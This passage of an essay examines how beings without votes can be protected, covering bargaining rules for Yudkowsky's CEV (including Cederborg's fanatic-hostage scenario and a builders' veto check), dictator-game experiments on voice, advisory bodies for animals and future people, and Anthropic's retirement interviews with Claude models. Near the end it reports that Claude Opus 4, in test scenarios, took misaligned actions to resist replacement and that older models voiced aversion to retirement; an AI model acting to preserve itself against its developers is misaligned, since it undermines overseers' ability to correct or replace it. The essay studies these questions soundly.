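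Yudkowsky's preference for prevention helps a little here, because keeping the lake full means preventing one specific outcome. The AI might also protect the minority as a side effect of something everyone wants, such as a general ban on killing. Extrapolated people may well agree that minorities deserve protection, but a minority that relies on this agreement depends on other people's concern and has no veto.

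Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rule within two days. In the same late revision that let a strong enough win rewrite the initial dynamic, he reclassified the rules about coherence as optional features of a pleasant future, to be included in the initial dynamic only if they didn't obstruct rewriting it. He pointed out that compromise is almost impossible to get rid of if people have to compromise on how to get rid of it. The change removes newcomers' veto over the decision they have most reason to block, a rewrite that takes away their standing.

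### Bargaining as if chance would decide

A later version of CEV gives objectors more leverage. It borrows a device the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested for people unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's confidence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe how the delegates could vote. The delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins.

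The pretence stops a majority from ignoring everyone else. A bloc with 51% of the votes has no reason to bargain if it is sure to win, but it will give something up to remove even a 10% chance of an outcome it hates. Newberry and Ord imagine a woman choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% confidence in a view on which only human welfare matters and the pie is the best choice. Three views on which eating pork is wrong share the other 60%, and on one of them, with 10%, eating clams is wrong too. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, so they probably settle on it, although only a tenth of them started out thinking it was the only acceptable choice.

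On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests using a parliament like this to combine people's extrapolated wishes. He expects it to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet their needs another way, so a small group that strongly objected could concentrate its influence on this issue and win.

The running example is less encouraging, because the incumbents do gain from P. Suppose they have admitted the newcomers, and everyone has one delegate. Without a deal, 90 delegates vote for P and 10 for R. Each incumbent expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.82, while each newcomer expects −44.5. Q is worth only 1 to an incumbent, so selfish incumbents won't agree to it. Any deal they would accept leaves P with at least 82 of the 100 votes, so P wins.

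The newcomers have little bargaining power because their favourite policy does the incumbents so little harm. If there were also a policy H that gave each newcomer 6 and each incumbent −100, the newcomers would vote for H. The lottery would then be worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2 to each incumbent, who would gladly settle for Q. The newcomers could protect themselves with the same ten votes as before, but only because they would now want something terrible for everybody else.

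### How a few hostile people could take over

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a tiny number of fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. They sincerely hold this as a moral view and aren't bluffing to get a better deal, so a delegate who represents them faithfully has to vote for that punishment.

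1. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless somebody offers them something they like better.
2. They would prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a tiny chance of the maximum.
3. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes create a real chance of the maximum. They would rather accept the lesser punishment than run that risk.
4. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

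The "lesser" punishment can be almost unimaginably bad, as long as the AI can devise something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for every heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates accept this because they believe the maximum punishment might otherwise be chosen, although it never could have been, since the option with the most votes was always going to win.

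Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. He supposes that 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

if they all want the same Heaven and an empty future counts as zero. The lottery is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to let the 1% use all the world's resources as they please. More generally, a hostile share s of the population can take everything once Hell is more than (1 − s)/s times as bad as Heaven is good. A single person among eight billion would need a Hell about eight billion times as bad.

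Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Dropping the lottery brings back the problem the lottery was meant to solve. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers a bloc of 51% who agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI would do so under any rule that always picks an option that beats each rival in a two-way vote. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea, because persecuting nearly half the country risks civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk, so the voting rule itself would have to protect the minority.

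Adding up utilities can go wrong too. One way to compare people is to rescale their utilities to have the same variance. Cederborg's Bob wants one specific successor AI and considers all the others equally worthless. If there are N options, rescaling puts Bob's favourite about √N units above the rest, while an ordinary person's best and worst options might be three or four units apart. Bob would outvote eight billion people once N passed roughly 10²¹, and there are far more possible AIs than that. He would get his way even if he wanted to hurt people.

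### Where the bargaining starts

The lottery is only one possible starting point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call the starting point the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if there is no deal. It strongly affects the deal, because no party accepts less than its payoff there, and a party with little to gain from a deal can hold out for better terms. Bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, and nothing in the world fixes the disagreement point, so somebody has to choose it.

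Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For the running example, it picks the policy, or the random mixture of policies, that maximises

(incumbent's gain)^0.9 × (newcomer's gain)^0.1

where the exponents are the two groups' shares of the population. The table gives the results for three starting points that they discuss.

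| If there is no deal | Each incumbent gets | Each newcomer gets | Bargained result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gets its own worst policy | 0 | −50 | P with a chance of 80%, otherwise Q |
| A lottery decides | 1.82 | −44.5 | P with a chance of about 88%, otherwise Q |
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | Q for certain |

The newcomers are safe only if the bargaining starts from the status quo. They can then refuse any deal that would make them worse off, which again sets a floor at zero. This starting point also removes the fanatics' advantage, because the heretics would be unharmed if there were no deal.

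Cederborg considers a similar repair, which would keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for changes that make nobody worse off. He rejects it because, in a population of billions, every possible action is worse for someone. A single person might sincerely prefer no AI at all to an AI that left heretics unpunished, and that person's objection would rule out every AI the heretics could accept. One reply is that a large enough benefit should usually win fanatics over, since they already trade with heretics, but a single refusal would still block everything. A more promising reply is that leaving a heretic unpunished does not harm the fanatic in any ordinary sense, though the AI would then need a rule about which wishes to count.

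### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg proposed such a rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI counts a preference about Steve only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same applies to preferences about everyone else whose wishes the AI extrapolates. The fanatics' delegates can then no longer put the maximum punishment to a vote, so nobody has to make concessions to them to prevent it.

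The rule removes some of the meddlesome preferences that Sen's theorem relies on. Steve can only stop the AI from counting certain reasons for a policy. He can't block the policy merely by showing that it hurts him, so he doesn't have a veto over outcomes.

The incumbents want to drain the lake under P because they want the water. That wish passes Cederborg's test because it isn't about the newcomers, who still lose 50 units each. If the incumbents disliked the newcomers, their concern weight would be negative, and the rule would in effect raise it to zero. They would still choose P, as they do whenever the weight is below about 0.18. The rule protects against malice but does little about indifference, which has probably done most of the harm to animals. A farmer who cages hens, for example, wants cheap eggs and has no particular wish for the hens to suffer.

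A broader reading of "about" would fix this only by creating another problem. If a preference is about Steve whenever satisfying it would affect him, the incumbents' wish for water is about the newcomers, but almost every other preference is also about almost everyone, and each person holds something close to a general veto. Cederborg says that the rule solves his problem under essentially any common-sense reading of its terms. That seems right for people who want heretics to suffer, but it is less clear when Steve is, for example, a violent neighbour. "Lock Steve up" is about Steve, but "keep me safe" is about the speaker, and the AI could satisfy the second wish by locking Steve up. That result is probably acceptable, but it means that the rule's effect depends heavily on how the AI describes a wish.

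The exception for well-being raises a similar difficulty. An inquisitor may sincerely want Steve to suffer for the good of his soul. If the inquisitor's idea of well-being decides the matter, the wish counts. If Steve's idea decides it, the exception adds little to the requirement that he approve. The AI could use a shared standard, but somebody has to write it, and if the group does, Steve is again subject to what the group thinks is good for him. Extrapolation would help with inquisitors who are wrong about souls, but it wouldn't settle an honest disagreement over whether a short, free life is better than a long, supervised one.

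A more basic problem for newcomers is that the rule covers only members of the extrapolation base. Cederborg's own horror story depends on torturing newly created minds, and his rule applies there because the fanatics use those minds to hurt heretics who belong to the base. A sadist who wanted to create minds simply to torture them would have a preference about beings the rule doesn't cover.

Extending the rule to newcomers wouldn't require giving them votes. The AI could ignore hostile wishes about a hen even if the hen understood nothing. Working out what the hen would approve of is much harder, and would require either a guardian or an extrapolation of what the hen would want. Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, which humans would regret having counted. That is a serious objection to giving animals a share of control over the world,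 but it is weaker here because the hen would decide only whether the AI may count people's wishes about the hen.

### Whether an AI can serve a group and protect its members

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg claims more broadly that no AI is safe for individuals unless each of them has meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. He also thinks an AI that does what a group wants can't give them that influence.

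His argument for the second point concerns Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it. The example assumes that the AI could change Dave without side effects, that everybody feels equally strongly, and that nobody has any views about personal autonomy or about whether the group should get its way. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives Dave influence over preferences about himself will leave him alone, so no AI can fit both descriptions.

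The argument is valid, but it assumes that nobody cares about autonomy. Real people do, and a group might want its AI to follow Cederborg's rule. He accepts that such an AI would often behave identically to one with the rule built in. But an AI that followed the rule only because the group wanted it to would drop the rule if the group changed its mind. Cederborg's disagreement with CEV is thus partly about entrenchment. Whether the rule could survive the AI rewriting itself is a separate question.

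Cederborg's argument that this influence is necessary is weaker. He reasons that a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find a way around any constraint, so Steve's safety depends on what the AI wants for him. Without influence over that, Steve has no reason to expect help rather than harm. He compares Steve to a cell in the body of a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer. Serving the man could mean killing every cell, and nobody would conclude that the AI had misunderstood the man.

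But people care about one another in a way they don't care about their cells. If most people wish Steve well, an AI that follows the group has some reason to help him, even though his own influence is tiny. This protection relies on other people's concern and shares its weaknesses. An entrenched right might also keep Steve safe without giving him any say over other people's wishes, if the AI treated the right as part of its goal rather than as an obstacle to get around. The kind of influence Cederborg describes may be a good way to protect individuals, but he hasn't shown that it is the only one.

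Some critics doubt that the problem will arise. One commenter on the essay thinks the first very capable AIs will follow instructions from particular people rather than serve all of humanity. Cederborg answers that CEV's supporters already expect a limited AI to come first, and that its owners could later use it to build something like CEV.

A more direct reply is that hostile wishes wouldn't survive extrapolation. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at his plan if the hatred faded. The AI therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky also expects hatreds to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the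 wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up.

This is persuasive about Fred, because his own principles condemn what he wants. Cederborg's fanatics have no such principle for the AI to appeal to. They think punishing heretics is right, and more knowledge might not persuade them otherwise. Most of them might still change their minds, but under the lottery a tiny remainder is enough to threaten others. Hatreds don't cancel with the lottery either, since each one adds to the threats that everyone else must bargain away. Where hatreds do cancel, it is because the target is in the base and objects, and the objection of a newcomer outside the base wouldn't be counted.

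### A selfish majority and a check by the builders

Extrapolation might also reveal that most people are selfish. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of humanity turned out to be nice. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. Only the 20% who cared about fairness would have a reason to oppose this rule, so it would pass. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility", but he refused to tinker with the procedure to rule it out, because that would put the programmers in charge of humanity's future. He would only let them stop the AI, either by refusing to start it or by appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

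On Arbital, he later worked out a more elaborate off switch for a case in which 90% of people are selfish. This majority would keep rights for themselves but make it legal to own artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy this so much that even a strongly opposed minority couldn't outbid them in the parliament. He proposed the following check.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and works out what it would do.
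2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They may approve or reject the result but can't amend it.
3. If they approve, the AI goes ahead.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out those parts of people's thinking that, given unchecked power, would disregard other people's wishes and welfare.
5. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

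Yudkowsky defends the filter in step 4 as poetic justice, because people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others have little ground to complain when others leave that part of them out.

The check makes it difficult for contributors to hold out for a better result. They can't ask for changes, and the AI removes from their thinking any idea that the fallback might suit them better. They judge only whether the original result is too horrible to allow. The AI also hides the check from the people in step 1, so that they can't adjust their wishes to pass it.

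But a veto that ignores the alternatives can let through an option that the veto holders like less than another. Suppose the majority has chosen P, and the contributors have a concern weight of 0.25. They score P at 180 − 125 = 55 and Q at 92.5, so they prefer Q. But P still scores above the status quo, which is zero, so they would not veto it if "too horrible" means worse than the status quo. They would veto P only if their concern weight were above 0.36, twice the weight at which they would start to prefer Q.

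More importantly, the builders hold the veto, not the artificial people in danger of slavery. Those people still depend on the concern of others, though a second group might now save them. Contributors may care more about artificial minds than the public does, but they may also have invested in a business that depends on owning such minds. Weighting the votes by contribution would then give the largest investors the most say. The filter in step 4 has a similar gap, since a person can care deeply about other humans and not at all about machines.

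Yudkowsky asks why the AI shouldn't include animals from the start if a check can make a wider extrapolation safe. He answers that animals don't sponsor the project, can't prevent it, and won't get angry at being left out. This explains why the builders of an AI might need to satisfy other humans first, but it also means that the beings least able to resist get no veto, however much they stand to lose.

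The contributors' own veto is temporary. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that at some point the programmers must set the AI irrevocably in motion and give up any special role. If a later rewrite allowed the torture of artificial minds, the contributors could no longer veto it.

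## Consultative voice and advisory bodies

A being with no vote or veto may still be able to tell the decision-makers how a policy would affect it. In the running example, suppose the incumbents believe that P would harm each newcomer by 3 units, when the real harm would be 50. With concern weight c, they score P at 180 − 30c and Q, as before, at 90 + 10c. Even at c = 1, P gets 150 and Q gets 100. Even very kind incumbents would therefore drain the lake, since they choose P unless c is above about 2.

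Now suppose a newcomer testifies truthfully and everyone believes the testimony. The threshold for choosing Q falls back to about 0.18, as in the original example. Incumbents whose c is below that know each newcomer will lose 50 units, but they go ahead anyway because the testimony hasn't made them care more about newcomers.

The incumbents may also believe only part of what they hear. If they think P would cost each newcomer h units, they prefer Q to P when

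c > 9/(h + 1)

The less the incumbents care, the larger the loss that testimony must convince them of. At c = 1 they need to believe in a loss of just over 8 units, at c = 0.5 a loss of 17, and at c = 0.2 a loss of 44, which is most of the actual loss.

They also have some reason to doubt it. Suppose the true loss were 10 and c were 0.5. Well-informed incumbents would choose P, but the newcomers could get Q by claiming a loss of 20. Incumbents who know this will discount any figure they hear. If they average their old estimate of 3 and the newcomers' figure of 50, the concern weight at which they switch to Q rises from 0.18 to about 0.33. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). When a speaker can say anything without penalty and wants something different from the listener, the speaker can convey only rough information, which generally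 gets rougher as their interests diverge.

An adviser who can inspect conditions directly, for example by visiting a lake, is easier to believe. This is one reason governments fill advisory bodies with scientists and veterinarians, and why some of these bodies can demand documents. But the expert incumbents trust most may not be the one newcomers would have chosen.

### Reasons, publicity and delay

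A hearing can also change a decision without supplying any new facts. If the deciders must answer in writing, they need an argument for P that goes beyond wanting the water. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster describes this effect as the civilising force of hypocrisy. People who defend selfish aims in public have to present them as principles, and the principles then constrain them a little. The constraint is weak when a respectable excuse is easy to find, and deciders can fulfil a duty to reply with a poor answer.

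Publicity can protect newcomers even from deciders who don't care about them, provided that the deciders care about the opinion of someone who does, such as their voters, their customers or a foreign government. Suppose each incumbent loses e units through embarrassment if the community adopts P after everyone has heard the newcomers' testimony. The score of P then falls by a further 90e. Incumbents with no concern for newcomers would choose Q once e was above 1, and at c = 0.1 an embarrassment of about 0.43 would be enough.

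A right to be heard can delay a decision as a side effect, because the decision-makers have to wait for the hearing. The delay gives people time to check the testimony and pass it on, but it changes the outcome only if something else changes in the meantime.

### Experiments on being heard

Economists study pure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept whatever the first gives. In *Voice matters in a dictator game*, Yamamori, Kato and colleagues (2007) let the recipient first request a share. The players were anonymous to each other, and the dictator was free to ignore the request. The dictator also learned almost nothing from it, since anyone would expect the recipient to want money. If voice worked only by informing the decision-maker, the requests should have made no difference.

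Yamamori and colleagues found that when recipients asked for less than half the money, dictators gave more to those who asked for more. The only dictators who ignored the requests were selfish ones who didn't care about the recipient.

This qualifies the result from the running example. A plea might raise the incumbents' concern weight from 0.15 to 0.20, which would be enough to save the lake, but incumbents who start at zero would probably stay at zero. The experiment may also overstate the effect of voice. Each dictator faced a single person and modest stakes, whereas a minister who receives a tenth report from the same committee is used to setting its reports aside.

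In *The Power of Asking* (2011), James Andreoni and Justin Rao varied who could speak in a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide $10 with another. Dictators gave more whenever the recipient could speak, and were most selfish when only the dictator could speak. A duty to explain a decision may therefore work badly without a duty to listen first, because people who only have to explain themselves can convince themselves that their decision is justified.

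Being heard also affects the person who speaks. In *How does voice matter?*, Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin tested four ways voice might matter in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the first player's proposed split and leave both with nothing. The second player therefore has a veto as well as a voice. The study found strong effects from the value people place on expressing themselves and from the expectations that speaking creates.

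The psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported the best-known experiment on consultative voice in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task and set each of them a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could no longer change the goal, but they still rated the procedure fairer than the students who had no say did. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of voice.

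A hearing can therefore be worth having even when it changes nothing, at least for beings who, unlike hens, understand that someone has listened to them. But the finding also means that decision-makers can use hearings to get people to accept a decision that has already been made. This doesn't always work. South Africa's Natives Representative Council advised the government on behalf of people who mostly could not vote for that government, and in the 1940s its members complained of talking into a toy telephone. The satisfaction of the people an advisory body consults is poor evidence that the body has influence. A better test is whether decisions change, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows for certain what the decision-makers would have done otherwise.

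### Advisory bodies for animals and future people

Animals and future people can't testify, so someone has to speak for them. Several countries have created official posts for this. Australia considered a similar body for Indigenous people, who already have the vote but make up less than 4% of the population.

| | Who appoints | Must the government reply? | Can it delay a decision? | What became of it |
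|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Animal Sentience Committee | A minister | Yes, to formal reports | No | At work since 2023 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | The speaker of parliament | No | In practice, by asking for time | Lapsed in 2006 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Two-thirds of parliament | Yes | Some administrative decisions | Reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 |
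| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Welsh ministers | Yes, with reasons for refusing | No | At work since 2016 |
| Australia's proposed Voice | For parliament to settle | No | No | Voters rejected it in 2023 |

The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) set up the British committee. The Act covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs. The committee can examine any central government policy at any stage, but only on whether ministers are paying "all due regard" to the harm the policy might do to animals. A minister who has considered the harm carefully and decided to inflict it can pass this test. In the running example, the committee can object that the incumbents believe P costs 3 when it costs 50, but it has no remit to object that c is too low. Its recommendations must also respect religious rites, cultural traditions and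 regional heritage, and these include several of the practices that hurt animals most.

The minister has to answer each report in Parliament within three months, not counting longer recesses. This duty applies only to formal reports, and when the Animal Sentience Committee (2026) sent MPs its opinion on how the law defines animals, it noted that the government did not have to respond. In April 2026 the committee's website listed ten reports, seven letters and six government responses. Two of the reports were only a month old, and the list may be missing responses to the others.

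Two of the replies show what the duty achieves. In November 2025 the committee reported on the UK government's decision to ban XL Bullies, a large type of dog that had been involved in a disproportionate number of attacks. Owners could keep their dogs if they registered them and kept them muzzled and on a lead in public. More than 57,000 did so, well above the official estimate, and the committee concluded that the ban had harmed the dogs' welfare more than the government expected. The *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026) accepts that the evidence had been limited and that muzzles and long stays in kennels can be bad for dogs, but the government kept the ban on grounds of public safety.

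That may well be the right decision, but the report came out almost two years after the ban took effect, when reversing it would have been awkward whatever the evidence. Like the students who spoke after the experimenter had set their goal, the committee could expect little more than a polite reply.

The second case concerned glue traps, sticky boards that hold rats and mice until they die or somebody kills them. England has banned their use without a licence since 2024, but shops can still sell them. In March 2026 the committee recommended that the government consider banning sales across the United Kingdom. The UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026) says the idea has merit and is under consideration. It proposes to wait for evidence from Scotland, where a ban on sales began in July, and notes that a ban in England would need a new Act of Parliament. The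 government made no commitment, although this time the committee had asked for an inexpensive measure that ministers already partly supported.

Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Animal Sentience Committee regarding their two new reports* (2026), a summary of the chair's letter to MPs, gives 9 July as the deadline for the reply on glue traps. The government's website dates the published reply 7 September. Ministers may have answered Parliament earlier. The Act sets no penalty for a late reply.

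Israel's commission had more power to obstruct. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created it in 2001, with a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, as the first commissioner. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills in a dozen fields, from the environment to education, though not on defence or foreign affairs. The law entitled him to enough time to prepare his opinion, which gave him leverage because a government in a hurry to pass a bill would rather make a concession than wait. Some members of the Knesset resented the office's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later repealed the law.

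Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints from the public, commented on bills and could intervene to suspend official decisions that threatened serious damage to the environment. A new constitution took effect in 2012 and merged the four ombudsmen into one office. Responsibility for future generations passed to a deputy, who can investigate and advise but mostly has to ask the chief ombudsman to act.

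In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the interests of future generations and creates a commissioner for those generations. A body must follow the commissioner's recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds an alternative, and it must publish its reasons. This duty is stronger than any the British committee can call on, because a body that wants to refuse has to justify its refusal.

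The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around Newport that would have crossed protected wetlands. A planning inspector recommended the road, but the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost of well over £1 billion and gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had. Howe's campaign probably helped, a better result than most advisory bodies achieve, though a government short of money might have dropped the road anyway.

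The two bodies that could delay decisions lost their independence or disappeared, while the two that can't are still at work. This is what one would expect if those who create an advisory body can also abolish it, and do so when its drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits. But four cases are too few to establish that decision-makers tolerate only advisers who can't obstruct them, and Hungary's government weakened many other checks on its power at the same time.

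### Indigenous voices in Australia

Australians had this danger in mind when they proposed to put an advisory body in the constitution. The elected Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission had advised the federal government and run programmes since 1990, but parliament abolished it in 2005 with the support of both main parties. Two earlier national bodies had lasted four and eight years.

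The proposed Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice could have made representations to parliament and the government on matters relating to Indigenous people. Nobody would have had to follow its advice or even answer it. The constitutional amendment would have entrenched little more than the body's existence, since parliament would have decided what powers it had and how its members were chosen.

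Some opponents objected to giving one group of citizens its own constitutional body. They also warned that people might ask the courts to overturn decisions that officials had made without considering the Voice's advice. Such challenges would have turned a right to be heard into a power to delay decisions. The government's chief legal adviser considered the amendment compatible with representative government, and parliament could have limited the legal effect of the advice. Some Indigenous opponents thought the proposal offered too little, and wanted a treaty first. On 14 October 2023 about 60% of voters rejected the amendment, including a majority in every state.

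Two states have gone ahead by ordinary legislation. South Australia passed its own First Nations Voice Act in March 2023. A year later, Indigenous voters elected 46 members of regional bodies, which supply the 12 members of a state-wide Voice. The Voice can address parliament about bills and meets regularly with the cabinet. Fewer than one in ten of those eligible voted. The low turnout gives ministers an easy reason to discount the Voice's advice, although high turnout was unlikely for a new body with no power to decide anything.

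Victoria's First Peoples' Assembly dates from 2019 and negotiated a treaty with the state government. An Act of 2025 made the Assembly permanent as part of a new public body, Gellung Warl, which was due to begin work in 2026. Members of parliament who introduce a bill have to state whether the Assembly had a chance to advise on it. This obliges them to think about consultation before they have committed themselves, but parliament can still pass the bill against the Assembly's advice. A parliamentary majority could also end the Assembly's permanent status. The state's opposition voted against the treaty and promised to repeal it within 100 days of taking office.

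### Ekeli's right to delay

The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed a power stronger than the Welsh commissioner's but weaker than a veto. Under the proposal in *Constitutional Experiments* (2009), one-third of a legislature's members could postpone a bill's final passage until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it, if they believed it could seriously harm future people. The model resembles two provisions of Denmark's constitution, which allow a third of the members of parliament to delay a bill on expropriating property until after an election and to send many other bills to a referendum.

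Ekeli wants to make a majority explain itself to the public before it does lasting damage. Future people can't sue or protest, but an election forces the bill's supporters to defend it against opponents who have an interest in explaining what is wrong with it. This process combines all four ways in which a voice can work: the minority brings information, the majority has to give reasons, the bill is delayed, and there is time for publicity.

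Suppose the 90 incumbents in the running example are the legislature. Stopping P without the rule requires 46 members who prefer Q, but the rule lets 30 members postpone it. The rule therefore matters when between 30 and 45 members have a concern weight above 0.18, and it protects the newcomers only if the election shifts enough of the other votes to Q. If the voters are as indifferent as the legislators, the rule only delays P by a few years.

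Limiting how long a group can delay a measure also limits what it can gain by holding out. Suppose Q would bring the incumbents 90 units of benefit, spread evenly over the next 20 years. A group that could postpone Q for two years could deprive them of 9 units, so they would concede no more than that to avoid the delay. A group with a permanent veto could demand up to 90. Ekeli's rule gives objectors a longer delay than Belgium's alarm bell does, and therefore more bargaining power.

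The rule can delay new laws but can't make a legislature act. This bias may hurt the people the rule is meant to help, because many of the worst risks to future people come from inaction. A third of the members could sincerely argue that a carbon tax would make future people poorer, and delay it until after the election. A court could check whether such claims were reasonable, as in Bosnia, but judges would have to rule on forecasts that span decades. The objectors are also legislators who need to please present-day voters, and neither future people nor the newcomers would have any part in choosing them.

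### Asking AI models for their views

Some AI developers have started to consult the models they build. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to interview its Claude models when it withdraws them from service. Staff will ask each model about its development and use, record its answers, and take particular care to document any preferences about future models. The company does not commit to acting on the preferences the models express. It also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, judged that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

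Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was broadly neutral about its retirement. The model asked for standardised interviews and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a page of advice for those users.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said it was at peace with its retirement and interested in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The plan was to post weekly essays for at least three months, which staff would review but not edit. Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to paying users, partly because so many people liked it, but did not promise to do the same for other models.

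So the company has granted requests that it did not have to grant, but granting them took little. If a request leaves incumbents x units worse off and is worth y to a newcomer, incumbents with concern weight c will grant it when cy > x. They will grant a request with a loss of 1 and a benefit of 50 at any c above 0.02, but giving up P for Q means losing 90 to save 510, which requires c above about 0.18. A developer that provides a blog probably has a c above zero, but the blog is little evidence of what the developer would do if a model objected to a profitable product. Anthropic itself describes acting on preferences as worthwhile at least when the burden is low.

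Anthropic makes a broader promise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. The company undertakes to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it and to try to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement. It already asks current models to comment on the document, and the web edition credits several of them as contributors. But Claude may express disagreement only through legitimate channels, and must not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist being corrected, retrained or shut down. Its voice is therefore almost purely consultative. Anthropic limits Claude to this role because nobody can yet verify whether a model's values are good enough to trust it with more.

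Consulting AI models may also make them safer. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 used ethical means to argue against its replacement when it could, but took what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned actions when the scenario left it no other option. A model that has a way to raise complaints may have less reason to take such actions. Decision-makers have often consulted people without votes for similar reasons, and this gives them a reason to keep doing so whether or not they care about those they consult.

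A model's statements to its developer are uncertain evidence of its interests, if it has any, because the developer's training influences how it talks about itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be unable to tell whether its reports about itself match what is happening inside it. It also acknowledges that a model's answers in a retirement interview can depend on the context, on whether the model believes the interview is genuine and on how far it trusts the company. Eleos AI, an AI welfare research group, interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025 and found that its statements about its own experience changed with how the questions were framed.

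Training a model to be calm about retirement makes its calm harder to interpret. Anthropic sees teaching models to relate to retirement more positively as part of the solution to their misbehaviour in tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained model would say it didn't mind retirement 90% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Someone who had thought the two equally likely could be about 82% confident, after hearing this answer, that the model didn't mind. If training raised the 20% to 80%, the same answer would justify only about 53% confidence.

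This uncertainty affects how to interpret a trend among Claude models. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models are often strongly averse to being retired and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic and that this has harmed them somewhat. They may equally have come to a more accurate view of their situation, since Anthropic now keeps their weights. Or neither generation may have anything at stake, and they may differ only in which sentences their training rewarded. Interviews alone can't distinguish these explanations.

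Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, draws a harsher conclusion in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He holds that AI systems feel nothing, and objects that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to think it may be conscious. He argues that a model trained to believe this could come to act as though it were entitled to rights, and that people might then be unable to control it. He is right that such a model's remarks about its own consciousness prove little. But a model trained to deny having feelings would provide no better evidence, so this point doesn't support his confidence that AI systems feel nothing. It is a reason to look for evidence that training has shaped less directly, such as what models choose when they have to give something up, or what researchers can find in their internal workings.

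Even with better evidence, timing would remain a problem. Anthropic interviews the model after deciding to retire it, so the answers can influence how the model is retired but hardly whether it is. Anthropic also asks about future models, and some of those decisions are still open, but there the old model is speaking for a successor that may want something else.

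## How entrenched protections are made and undone

How hard it is to remove an entrenched protection depends on who has to agree. In the running example, the newcomers' floor at zero stops P only until somebody repeals the floor.

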